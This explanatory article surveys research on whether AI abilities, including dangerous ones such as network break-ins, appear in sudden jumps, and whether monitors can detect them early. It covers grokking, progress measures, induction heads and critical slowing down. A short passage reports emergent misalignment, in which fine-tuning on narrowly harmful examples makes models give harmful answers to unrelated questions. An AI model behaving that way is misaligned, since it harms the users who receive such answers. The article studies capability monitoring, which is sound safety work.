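The researchers found a similar split in real language models. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they randomised the last part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, in 80 ways and trained each copy further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the extra training data, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With over 20% MMLU questions, all 80 scored around that level or better. The near-zero scores came from failing to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this experiment shows a jump in following a format more than in knowledge.

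A developer usually has only one large run to monitor, so it cannot average over 200 runs. If Zhao and colleagues' account holds for dangerous abilities, tests on smaller models can at best give the probability that the next run will have the ability. Restarting training with a different seed could also produce a model with an ability that the first model lacked.

Combining results from many models can also hide jumps. The survey reports that Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks across collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models. But if different families of models gain an ability at different sizes, combining them will blur any jumps within each family.

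Researchers still dispute whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) introduces them as capabilities that appear suddenly with scale, then notes the dispute. Scoring and small test sets account for much of the apparent suddenness, especially in arithmetic, but some sharp changes persist under continuous scores. It is unknown how many dangerous capabilities only appear to emerge suddenly and how many really do, since these experiments mostly concern arithmetic, exams and simple language tasks.

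### Which score should a monitor use?

A monitor can often replace an abrupt curve with a smooth one by rescoring the same outputs. Suppose breaking into a test network takes ten steps, and the model completes each with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of a complete break-in rises from 0.1% to 11%. At 0.5, twenty full attempts would almost certainly all fail, but a test of the individual steps would show that the model already succeeds at half of them and needs only moderate improvement before complete break-ins become common.

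Completing the whole task still matters, because an attacker who finishes nine steps out of ten may have done no damage. Hu and colleagues made a similar objection to the 2023 paper, arguing that a smooth alternative score does not explain the sudden increase in the score that people care about. Calling a jump an artefact of scoring can therefore be misleading if harm requires every step to succeed, because the exact-match score then reflects a real change in danger, even though the underlying skills grew gradually.

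An average over the steps can also give false warnings. Suppose the model succeeds at nine steps 99% of the time and at the tenth only 1% of the time. Its average is 89%, which would imply a 32% chance of completing the task if the steps were equally difficult. The true chance is about 0.9%. If the model then learned the tenth step suddenly, the danger would jump too, with little warning from the average. A monitor should track each step separately, especially those the model still fails.

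The complete-task score at which a model becomes dangerous depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A method that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. If failed attempts require few resources and go unnoticed, a model could be dangerous even if it scores near zero on an ordinary test, and repeated sampling would be a more realistic test. If one failure would expose the attacker, the single-attempt success rate matters more.

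## What changes inside a network before it suddenly generalises?

Rescoring a model's answers on a continuous scale can reveal progress that a coarse test hides, but sometimes even the continuous score stays flat until shortly before an ability appears. In those cases, any gradual change is inside the network. Researchers understand these internal changes best in small networks that show grokking, or delayed generalisation.

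Power and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on equations of the form *a* ∘ *b* = *c*. The network had about 400,000 parameters, and an arbitrary symbol stood for each number. The symbols didn't show that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. In the division example from the first section, the loss on unseen problems rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Someone extrapolating the curve during that rise would have predicted that the network would keep getting worse.

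The wait before the network generalised depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a task about combining permutations of five objects, the network needed to train on roughly 25–30% of all possible problems to generalise in a reasonable time. In that range, cutting the training data by 1% lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With larger training sets, performance on seen and unseen problems improved more nearly together. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to the training method.

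### The circuit behind modular addition

To study what changes inside a network before it generalises, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and soon answered all of these correctly. Its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training problems), then rose to nearly 100%.

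The team then took the finished network apart and worked out its method, which resembles adding times on a clock face:

1. The network turns each number *a* into an angle, *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine.
2. It adds the two angles with the school identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the matching identity for the sine. A full turn leads back to the starting point, just as modular addition requires.
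3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This has its largest value, 1, when *c* is correct.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the results.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. The network that the team studied most closely used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, and the correct one scores 5.

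Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions worse.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once the team knew the finished mechanism, they could look for it in the saved checkpoints. They defined two new quantities to do this. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the addition circuit, the part of the network that carries out the addition, becomes able to solve problems on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when only those five frequencies are removed. It is low while the network can still answer from memory, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

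| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen problems | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the training loss and the loss on unseen problems changed little. Excluded loss rose throughout, which means the network was gradually switching from recalling the training answers to calculating them. The sum of its squared parameters fell steadily. The network started to succeed on new problems only during cleanup, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

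Exact-match scoring cannot explain this plateau, because the loss on unseen problems, a continuous measure, was also flat. The jump in behaviour was real, but the mechanism behind it had taken thousands of epochs to form. A team relying on behavioural tests would have missed this process, because a checkpoint from epoch 9,000 would have failed nearly every unseen problem even though it already contained most of what it needed to solve them.

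### Why the general solution wins

Once a network answers every training problem correctly, it is not obvious why it should go on to learn a different method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general method is cheaper. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (*α*/2) × (sum of squared parameters)

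where *α* sets the strength of the decay. Making the parameters larger makes the network's answers more confident, which lowers the first term and raises the second. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters. Suppose a memorising circuit needs squared parameters that add up to 400, and a generalising circuit gives equally confident answers with 100. The memorising circuit then carries four times the penalty, and training can reduce the total loss by weakening it and strengthening the other.

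"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" proposes that delayed generalisation requires three conditions: the network has both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. The paper tests these conditions in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one general and one memorised, whose strengths training could adjust. With all three conditions met, the general table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorised one. When the general table was less efficient, the simulated network never generalised. When training could strengthen both tables equally fast, the network generalised without delay.

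The theory also explains why more data helps. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a circuit that performs addition needs no change. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two behaviours that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" predicts an effect it calls "ungrokking". If a network that has already generalised continues training on a dataset below a critical size, memorising the data takes smaller weights than generalising, so the network should lose its general ability. In the paper's experiments, accuracy on unseen problems fell from 100% to nearly zero. As the theory predicted, accuracy after the further training changed sharply with the size of the smaller dataset and hardly depended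 on the strength of the weight decay.

The other, "semi-grokking", is a late rise to a middling score in a network whose training set is near the critical size. It was hard to produce, and at least 6 of 200 runs, with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 problems, clearly showed it. One example settled at 83% accuracy. Many other runs stayed at a middling score for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before generalising fully. A developer watching these could easily have mistaken a pause for the limit of what the network could learn.

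Successfully predicting new behaviour supports the theory more strongly than fitting known curves well. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is still incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step runs. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favours efficient circuits in some other way, which would act more slowly than weight decay.

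### A jump without memorisation

Competition with memorised answers cannot be the only source of sudden learning. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which predates both of these studies, reports abrupt improvement in networks that received fresh examples at every step and so had no fixed training set to memorise.

The task was sparse parity. Each input is a string of, say, 50 random bits, and the label says whether the number of 1s among a few relevant bits is odd or even. Nothing in the input marks which bits are relevant. If three are, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess based on two of the right bits and one wrong one matches the label half the time, which is no better than chance.

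Nearly all the types of network that Barak and colleagues tried showed a long stretch of no apparent progress, followed by a rapid fall in errors. Their results suggest that training does not simply search at random until it finds the right bits. A random search would finish within a tenth of its median time in about 7% of attempts, or roughly 70,000 times in a million, but they ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start. The time needed also depended much more on the network's starting parameters than on which random examples it received.

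Their mathematical analysis points to steady progress instead. At each step, the relevant bits receive a slightly stronger push, on average, than the irrelevant ones. This difference grows over repeated steps but hardly affects the network's answers until it is large. For one idealised design, they proved that the error rate stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before the network solves the task.

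Two of the network designs tested had no plateau, and their errors fell steadily from the start. The task was the same, so the choice of network determined whether the ability emerged abruptly or smoothly here.

### Measures built with hindsight

Barak and colleagues introduced the idea of a progress measure, a quantity that improves smoothly before the behaviour changes, and Nanda and colleagues used restricted and excluded loss as examples. Such a measure would let a safety team follow a curve instead of facing an unpredictable jump. But researchers built these measures from the finished circuit, so they rely on the hindsight that Barez and colleagues find in nearly all early warnings.

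To compute restricted loss at epoch 5,000, someone monitoring the addition network needs to know which five frequencies the finished network will use. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 distinct frequencies, and Varma and colleagues suggest that the choice may vary with the random starting point. A monitor could instead track all 56 separately and watch for a few that grow, but they would first have to know that the network was going to add numbers by rotating angles. Nobody knew this until Nanda and colleagues had analysed a network that could already add this way.

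The same paper includes a measure that does not require knowing the five frequencies in advance. It tracks how concentrated the network's parameters are in a few frequencies. It rose sharply during cleanup, when the loss on unseen problems was already dropping, so it would have given much less warning than excluded loss.

Even with the right measure, developers would need to know how to interpret it. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a network will suddenly generalise. Excluded loss rises for 8,000 epochs, and no known level indicates that the network is about to generalise.

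The hindsight problem is less serious when developers repeatedly train networks on the same task. Once they have found a circuit in one run, they know what to look for in the next, provided the next network learns the same method. To show that this works, they would have to record forecasts on new runs and score them.

Researchers also differ on what a progress measure is for. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) define it as a function of the network's parameters and the training step that shows whether a phenomenon such as grokking is occurring. This definition does not require advance warning. They consider earlier measures cumbersome and propose a simpler one for modular arithmetic, the average distance between the network's internal representations of consecutive numbers. This measure is useful when there are no unseen problems to test on, but it gives no advance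 warning because it follows the loss on unseen problems almost exactly.

### Do these measures give advance notice?

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) adapts the existing measures to a new task, in which a network must determine whether two whole numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). On a grid of the possible pairs, the correct answers form a checkerboard. The paper's version of restricted loss uses only the checkerboard part of the network's output.

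In the four runs examined, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary loss on unseen problems did. One run on this task fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs at epoch 9,625, so 50 epochs is about half a percent of the time between the two. Excluded loss kept falling throughout the plateau and rose only around the time the network generalised. Two measures modelled on the work of Barak and colleagues did no better. The distance the parameters had moved from their starting values levelled off early, and the strength of the checkerboard pattern inside the network stayed near zero until the network generalised.

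Lin and Wang knew the correct rule before training began, so they knew exactly which pattern to look for, but it did not appear early on this task. Though four runs of one small network cannot show how common this is, they do show that grokking does not always involve the long, visible build-up seen in modular addition.

The same study did find an earlier sign of change. Lin and Wang copied a checkpoint, made the weight decay slightly stronger or weaker for 500 epochs, returned it to its original value, and recorded how much sooner or later the copy generalised. For copies made early in the plateau, the results followed no pattern. From the middle of the plateau onwards, stronger decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker decay delayed it, in proportion to the size of the change. This pattern was present roughly 4,000 epochs before the original network reached 90% accuracy.

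Training copies of the network gave good evidence that something inside it had changed, but the method could not serve as an alarm. It measures when each copy generalises, so the researchers had to train the copies until they had the ability. A single run required 3,310 copies. Lin and Wang also chose runs with a long plateau and a sharp rise. Of the 1,000 networks they first trained on this task, 177 reached 95% accuracy and 105 met all the criteria, and they analysed 30. They could have used the 823 networks that did not reach 95% to measure how often a signal gives a false alarm.

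In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the need to know the rule. They divided a network into its last layer, which picks the answer, and the earlier layers, which turn each input into a list of numbers called a representation. Their main measure, the critical dimension, measures how cleanly the representations separate by correct answer. Roughly, they project the representations onto fewer, randomly chosen dimensions and find the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the groups at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means cleaner separation.

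The researchers trained two types of network on modular addition, on combining permutations and on sparse parity. For every network and task, the critical dimension was already falling before accuracy on unseen problems began to rise sharply. About 20% to 80% of its total fall came before that point when measured on training data, and about 5% to 50% when measured on unseen data. They concluded that the representations improve slowly throughout training, while the last layer adapts quickly to the training examples and so hides the improvement.

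These percentages also depend on the final value, which is unknown during training. Suppose the critical dimension starts at 60 and has fallen to 50. If it will end at 40, half of the change is complete, but if it will end at 10, only a fifth is. A curve that falls gradually through every stage also does not show when accuracy will rise.

The measure also needs the correct answers to group the inputs. It doesn't require knowing the rule, but someone must already have labelled examples of the task, so it would be of little use for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

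One of Chou and colleagues' experiments shows that such a measure can also miss a late improvement. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Chou and colleagues repeated the image example, in which a network learns to read handwritten digits from only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and starts with unusually large parameters. The critical dimension went up before accuracy on unseen images did, which means the representations were getting worse. With more ordinary training, the delay disappeared. Chou and colleagues regard this as spurious grokking, partly because the network ended at about 80% accuracy on a task where a much simpler method reaches nearly 98%. But accuracy did rise late, and a team waiting for the critical dimension to fall would have had no warning of it.

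A simpler candidate is the total size of the parameters, which researchers can compute without knowing anything about the task. It fell during circuit formation in the addition network. But on Lin and Wang's even-or-odd task, it stayed within about 4% of its initial plateau value until around the time the network generalised, and Chou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it increased during the transition. None of these quantities has yet been a reliable early sign of generalisation, even across the small tasks on which researchers study grokking.

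### How language model pretraining differs

Barez and colleagues caution that grokking experiments differ from language model pretraining in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes over the data, and that no study has shown that the experiments' quantitative conclusions carry over directly to pretraining. For example, Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,800 or so problems 40,000 times each, while a language model is trained on an enormous body of text, most of it only a few times.

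More training data should shorten the delay before a network generalises, but the improvement may still be abrupt. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough training problems, the gap between the losses on seen and unseen problems disappeared, but both losses still dropped sharply some way into training. The parity networks also improved abruptly, even with a constant supply of new examples. Abrupt learning in a language model therefore need not follow a long period of perfect training scores, as it does in grokking.

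The number of circuits also affects how abruptly a network generalises. Varma and colleagues attribute the sharpness of grokking to a gap between two groups of circuits, one quick to learn but inefficient, the other slow to learn but efficient. A language model needs separate circuits for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and Varma and colleagues expect these to vary widely in both speed and efficiency. With many circuits filling the gap, more efficient ones could replace less efficient ones in small steps.

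The work involved is another obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual analysis to understand one circuit in a one-layer network, and they expect larger models to require automated methods and task-independent measures. Lin and Wang's approach requires a long, clearly defined plateau and a single sharp rise, and they warn that more complex tasks may have neither.

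## Do language models acquire abilities in jumps while they train?

Language models acquire some abilities in jumps. The best-documented jump comes early in pretraining and affects how models use any text they are given. Other jumps are harder to find because they barely change the total loss.

### Induction heads

In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice. When "Mrs" appears a third time, a model that uses this pattern will predict "Dursley" again. Transformers do this with two attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. A head in an early layer stores, at each position, the token that came just before. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, finds a position where the stored token matches the current one and raises the probability of the token at that position. This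 method works for any pair of tokens, so researchers test for it with repeated random sequences, which no model can have memorised.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed these heads through the training of 34 transformers. It also measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from earlier text, by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap grew to about 0.4 in models of very different sizes, and it stayed there for the rest of the run. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

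Induction heads formed in the same window, about 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. The total loss curve normally flattens out steadily, but here it briefly became steeper, producing a small bump. Some predictions got worse, including the one after the third "Mrs" in the Harry Potter passage, where the next word is "Potter".

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of the network. An induction head normally needs another head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model can't form one. In the modified design, each head could match on a blend of a token and the token before it, which removed the need for the earlier head. One-layer models, which normally develop little in-context learning, then developed it, and deeper models developed it sooner than usual.

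Switching off the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational and comes from only about 15 checkpoints per model. Something more general, such as learning to combine the work of different layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the jump in in-context learning in those models. The jump is hard to dismiss as a scoring effect because it appears in the loss, which is continuous.

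### Gradual parts beneath a sharp change

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for gradual changes underlying this jump. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each with a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could find the answer only by looking back at the labeled characters. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, because the model had learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence but not which one was right. It then rose quickly to 99.99%.

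All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and the other seven reached about the same without it. This redundancy did not explain the jump, because a network with only one working head in its second layer still learned abruptly, though somewhat later.

The gradual changes were in smaller components. Singh and colleagues identified three: storing the preceding token, finding the match, and copying the label to the output. They then trained networks in which some of these worked perfectly from the start. The loss fell smoothly with no plateau when only copying remained to be learned, and close to smoothly when only matching remained.

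A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how components that improve gradually can produce a jump in ability. The three components have strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and the ability has strength *abc*, with a target of 1. Training to reduce the squared error changes *a* at the rate *bc*(1 − *abc*), so each component improves slowly while the other two are weak. If all three start at 0.1, the ability starts at 0.001 and reaches 0.01 at time 5.4, 0.125 at time 8.1 and 0.73 at time 9.5. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1 instead, the ability climbs from 0.1 to 0.73 by time 1.2, rising fastest at the start.

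The smooth curves are of limited use to a monitor because they came from networks in which the researchers had already supplied the other components. In an ordinary run, each component slows the development of the others. Singh and colleagues also say it is unclear how existing progress measures could have uncovered the three components.

The data affect when the jump happens, and the components help explain why. Adding more kinds of character slowed matching, adding more labels slowed copying, and either change delayed the whole ability. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, at least in a minimal task and a modified transformer. Doubling the context length would therefore make the wait about four times as long.

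### Structure before grammar and facts

When a language model learns grammar, one jump can lead to another. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers tracked this syntactic attention by checking how often the heads' strongest links matched the grammatical links in newspaper sentences.

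The loss dropped steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, syntactic attention rose abruptly and then levelled off. Later in the drop, the model began to do much better on a grammar test, in which it should prefer sentences like "the patients respect themselves" to "the patients respect himself". Both rises remained sharp when Chen and colleagues replaced the accuracy scores with continuous ones.

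They then added a penalty to the loss that discouraged syntactic attention. When the penalty applied throughout training, the model scored 67% on the grammar test after 100,000 steps, compared with 74% in normal training and 50% for guessing. Its loss was also higher, at 2.02 rather than 1.77. This is better evidence than timing alone that the model's grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern, or on something closely tied to it.

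Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps produced a slightly better model at step 100,000, with a loss of 1.75, although the advantage faded with longer training. When the penalty lasted longer, the model learned another way to reduce its loss, in a separate jump at around step 6,000. After that, it never showed the usual spike in syntactic attention, even after the penalty was removed. Removing the penalty in the middle of this alternative jump produced the worst models. A developer who blocks the mechanism behind one jump may therefore cause another jump, driven by a different mechanism.

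Syntactic attention would have been a useful but limited warning sign in these runs. It appeared before the grammatical ability did, but the loss had already begun to fall steeply by then, so anyone watching the loss would also have noticed a change. The spike in syntactic attention can suggest that an improvement is coming, but not how large it will be, because among models trained from different random seeds, those with stronger syntactic attention were not better at grammar.

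Factual knowledge can also depend on a structure that forms first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, university, employer and so on. They tested it on new wordings to check that it had learned the facts and not just the sentences.

The model quickly learned which answers were common. If birthplaces were spread evenly over 100 cities, it would give each city a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. Its performance then stayed at that level for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

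During the plateau, the model's attention to the person's name when it had to state a fact grew steadily, while its score stayed flat. To test whether this attention affected learning, Zucchet and colleagues took the attention patterns from one model's checkpoints and imposed them on new models trained from scratch. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made the new models learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated it. Their explanation is that until the model attends to the name, training spreads its corrections over irrelevant words.

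Knowledge then accumulated gradually, so the curve had a sharp bend but no vertical step. The model also began giving confident, false answers about people it had never seen as soon as it started to learn real facts. A new ability can thus bring a new fault, which a test of the ability alone will not detect.

### Why the total loss hides jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for how a model can learn abruptly while its loss falls smoothly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each either learned or not. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first.

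For example, suppose the share of predictions that need the *k*-th skill is proportional to 1/*k*², and that skill takes *k*² units of training to learn. The loss on those predictions is 1 until the model learns the skill and 0 afterward.

| Training time | Skills learned | Total loss | Fall caused by the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.110 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.058 | 0.0061 |
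| 2,500 | 50 | 0.012 | 0.00024 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

By the hundredth skill, each jump removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, and the total loss follows a smooth curve. But on the few predictions that need that skill, the loss falls from 1 to 0 all at once. More generally, if the share of predictions that need the *k*th skill falls as 1/*k*^(α+1), the loss remaining after *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α.

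Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen in a real network. They combined 500 versions of the sparse parity task from the previous section, some much more common than others, and trained small networks on all of them together. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, each at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly.

It is much less certain that language models work this way. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most improved at several sizes. Perhaps most predictions draw on many skills, or perhaps learning is gradual. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

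Later theories keep only parts of this account. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the account usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with additional training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of common and rare skills from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. If that is right, the total loss may be smooth because networks learn individual skills smoothly, and there would be fewer hidden jumps to find.

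### Searching for the hidden jumps

One way to look for hidden jumps is to examine the loss on each example separately. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried this on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. They recorded its loss on 5,000 answer digits every 20 steps and grouped the digits whose losses changed in similar ways.

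The groups mostly separated digits by their position in the answer, such as the tens or the hundreds, but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1 to the next column. Carries made up at most about 51% of any group. A single digit can depend on several skills, and its loss curve blends them.

The researchers therefore split the loss a second time, according to how the parameters had moved. Each stretch of training moves the parameters through a space with millions of dimensions. The part of a loss change due to movement in one direction is approximately

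(slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

plus a correction for curvature. Their method, POLCA, calculates this for each example and a selected set of directions, then groups examples whose losses change together along the same direction. One of the resulting groups was 97% carries.

POLCA also found groups in a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Many corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's opening clause. Some changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same words was smooth.

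These results show that a smooth loss curve can hide separate skills, but they are weaker evidence of how many skills arrive in jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues date each breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. Their method also relies on hindsight, because they choose directions using checkpoints from the whole run and discard directions that did not reduce the loss by the end. The method would be harder to apply to large models, because the calculations take a lot of compute and developers would have to save checkpoints very often.

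A monitor could instead watch the text a model produces, which avoids having to decide in advance which skill to test. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) compared responses to a fixed prompt from checkpoints before and after a given point in training. Their score is 0 if the two sets of responses are indistinguishable and 1 if an ideal classifier could always tell them apart, so a peak marks a sudden change.

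In Pythia models, some changes affected responses to many prompts and coincided with rapid movement in the parameters. Others came at different times for different prompts, so the choice of prompts still matters. A peak shows only that the responses changed, which could mean a new ability, a new style or a new mistake.

### Does the timing repeat from run to run?

If jumps come at the same point in every run, a developer can learn from one run when to test the next. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public comparison. It covers ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the runs of each size differ only in their random seeds.

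On the tests that these models could do at all, scores began to improve at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, regardless of model size or seed. That is close to the start of the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, although van der Wal and colleagues did not check when the heads formed in each run. Despite the similar timing, agreement on individual questions between runs that differed only in their seeds was about halfway between chance and perfect.

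Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest model size, had sudden spikes in loss and falls in accuracy. Statistics of their parameters, such as the average size and spread of the weights, began to look unusual long before accuracy fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably from those statistics, which is too late to be much use.

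This consistency contrasts with the small addition networks of Zhao and colleagues, where only some runs learned a general method. The difference may arise because using context and basic grammar helps with almost every sentence, so training strongly favors learning them in every run. A rare or difficult skill may be much more sensitive to the random seed, and dangerous skills are more likely to be rare or difficult.

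### Sudden changes in tendency

A model's tendencies can also change abruptly without the model gaining a new ability. The PolyPythias models suddenly developed a strong preference for male words at about the time they started to learn grammatical gender, between training steps 100 and 1,000.

A more worrying example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) found that this change came suddenly during fine-tuning and matched a sudden change inside the model. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) found that the behaviour changed after the peak in the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the parameters.

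These models could presumably have written harmful answers before the fine-tuning, with the right prompt. A test that tries to bring out a model's full abilities might therefore give the same result before and after the jump. To notice the jump, developers also have to test what the model does when nobody is prompting it towards harm.

### Abilities that combine many skills

Evidence about single skills does not directly apply to hacking and similar abilities, which draw on many skills at once. Skills that a model learns at different times can still add up to a gradual rise in ability. But according to Michaud and colleagues, performance on a task improves abruptly if the task depends on one skill, or on several that the model learns at about the same time.

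Performance on a task that requires several skills can also jump, because the model cannot complete the task until it has learned all of them. Testing each skill separately shows which ones the model still lacks, but not when it will learn them.

Chess provides a real example across model sizes. Chen and colleagues recall that only large models could find a move that gives immediate checkmate, but smaller models had improved steadily with size at making legal moves, which is a prerequisite. This improvement showed progress toward finding checkmate that the checkmate score did not show.

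Abilities that share a component could also jump together. In-context learning helps a model with almost any long document, which is why its arrival was visible even in the total loss. If several dangerous tasks depended on the same missing component, such as reliably noticing and correcting mistakes, a jump in that component could improve performance on all of them at once. Testing each task separately would give little warning unless somebody also tested the component.

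None of these studies followed an ability as complex as hacking through a single training run. Most used models with fewer than 500 million parameters, and the changes they describe mainly come early in training, long before a model could be dangerous. The studies also concern models that learn from text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers, may produce a different pattern.

Jumps that come late in pretraining may be slower. In simple forms of training, if one skill matters in a hundredth as many examples as another, the average gradient toward learning it is about a hundredth as large. If the rarer skill develops independently of other skills, its whole learning curve, including the steep part, should take about a hundred times as many steps. A rise that takes 200 steps for the common skill would then take 20,000 for the rare one, long enough to include several checkpoints.

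## Can a jump be predicted before it happens?

Researchers can predict some jumps in small networks if they already know which internal structure forms first. So far they have done this for simple abilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence. To predict an ability whose mechanism nobody has studied, a safety team would need a more general warning sign, and one candidate comes from physics and ecology.

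### Critical slowing down

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return and wanders further from the centre. Ecologists and climate scientists look for this effect, called critical slowing down, as a sign that a lake, a coral reef or the climate is about to change abruptly.

Let *x* be the ball's distance from the bottom and *k* the curvature of the bowl there. The ball drifts back at rate *kx*, so a displacement shrinks as exp(−*kt*) and the recovery time is 1/*k*. Random nudges of strength *σ* keep the ball moving. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the variance of its position as *σ*²/(2*k*), and the correlation between positions a time *τ* apart as exp(−*kτ*). If *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, the recovery time and the variance grow tenfold, and the correlation between positions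 one time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer can measure the variance and the correlation without knowing why the bowl is changing.

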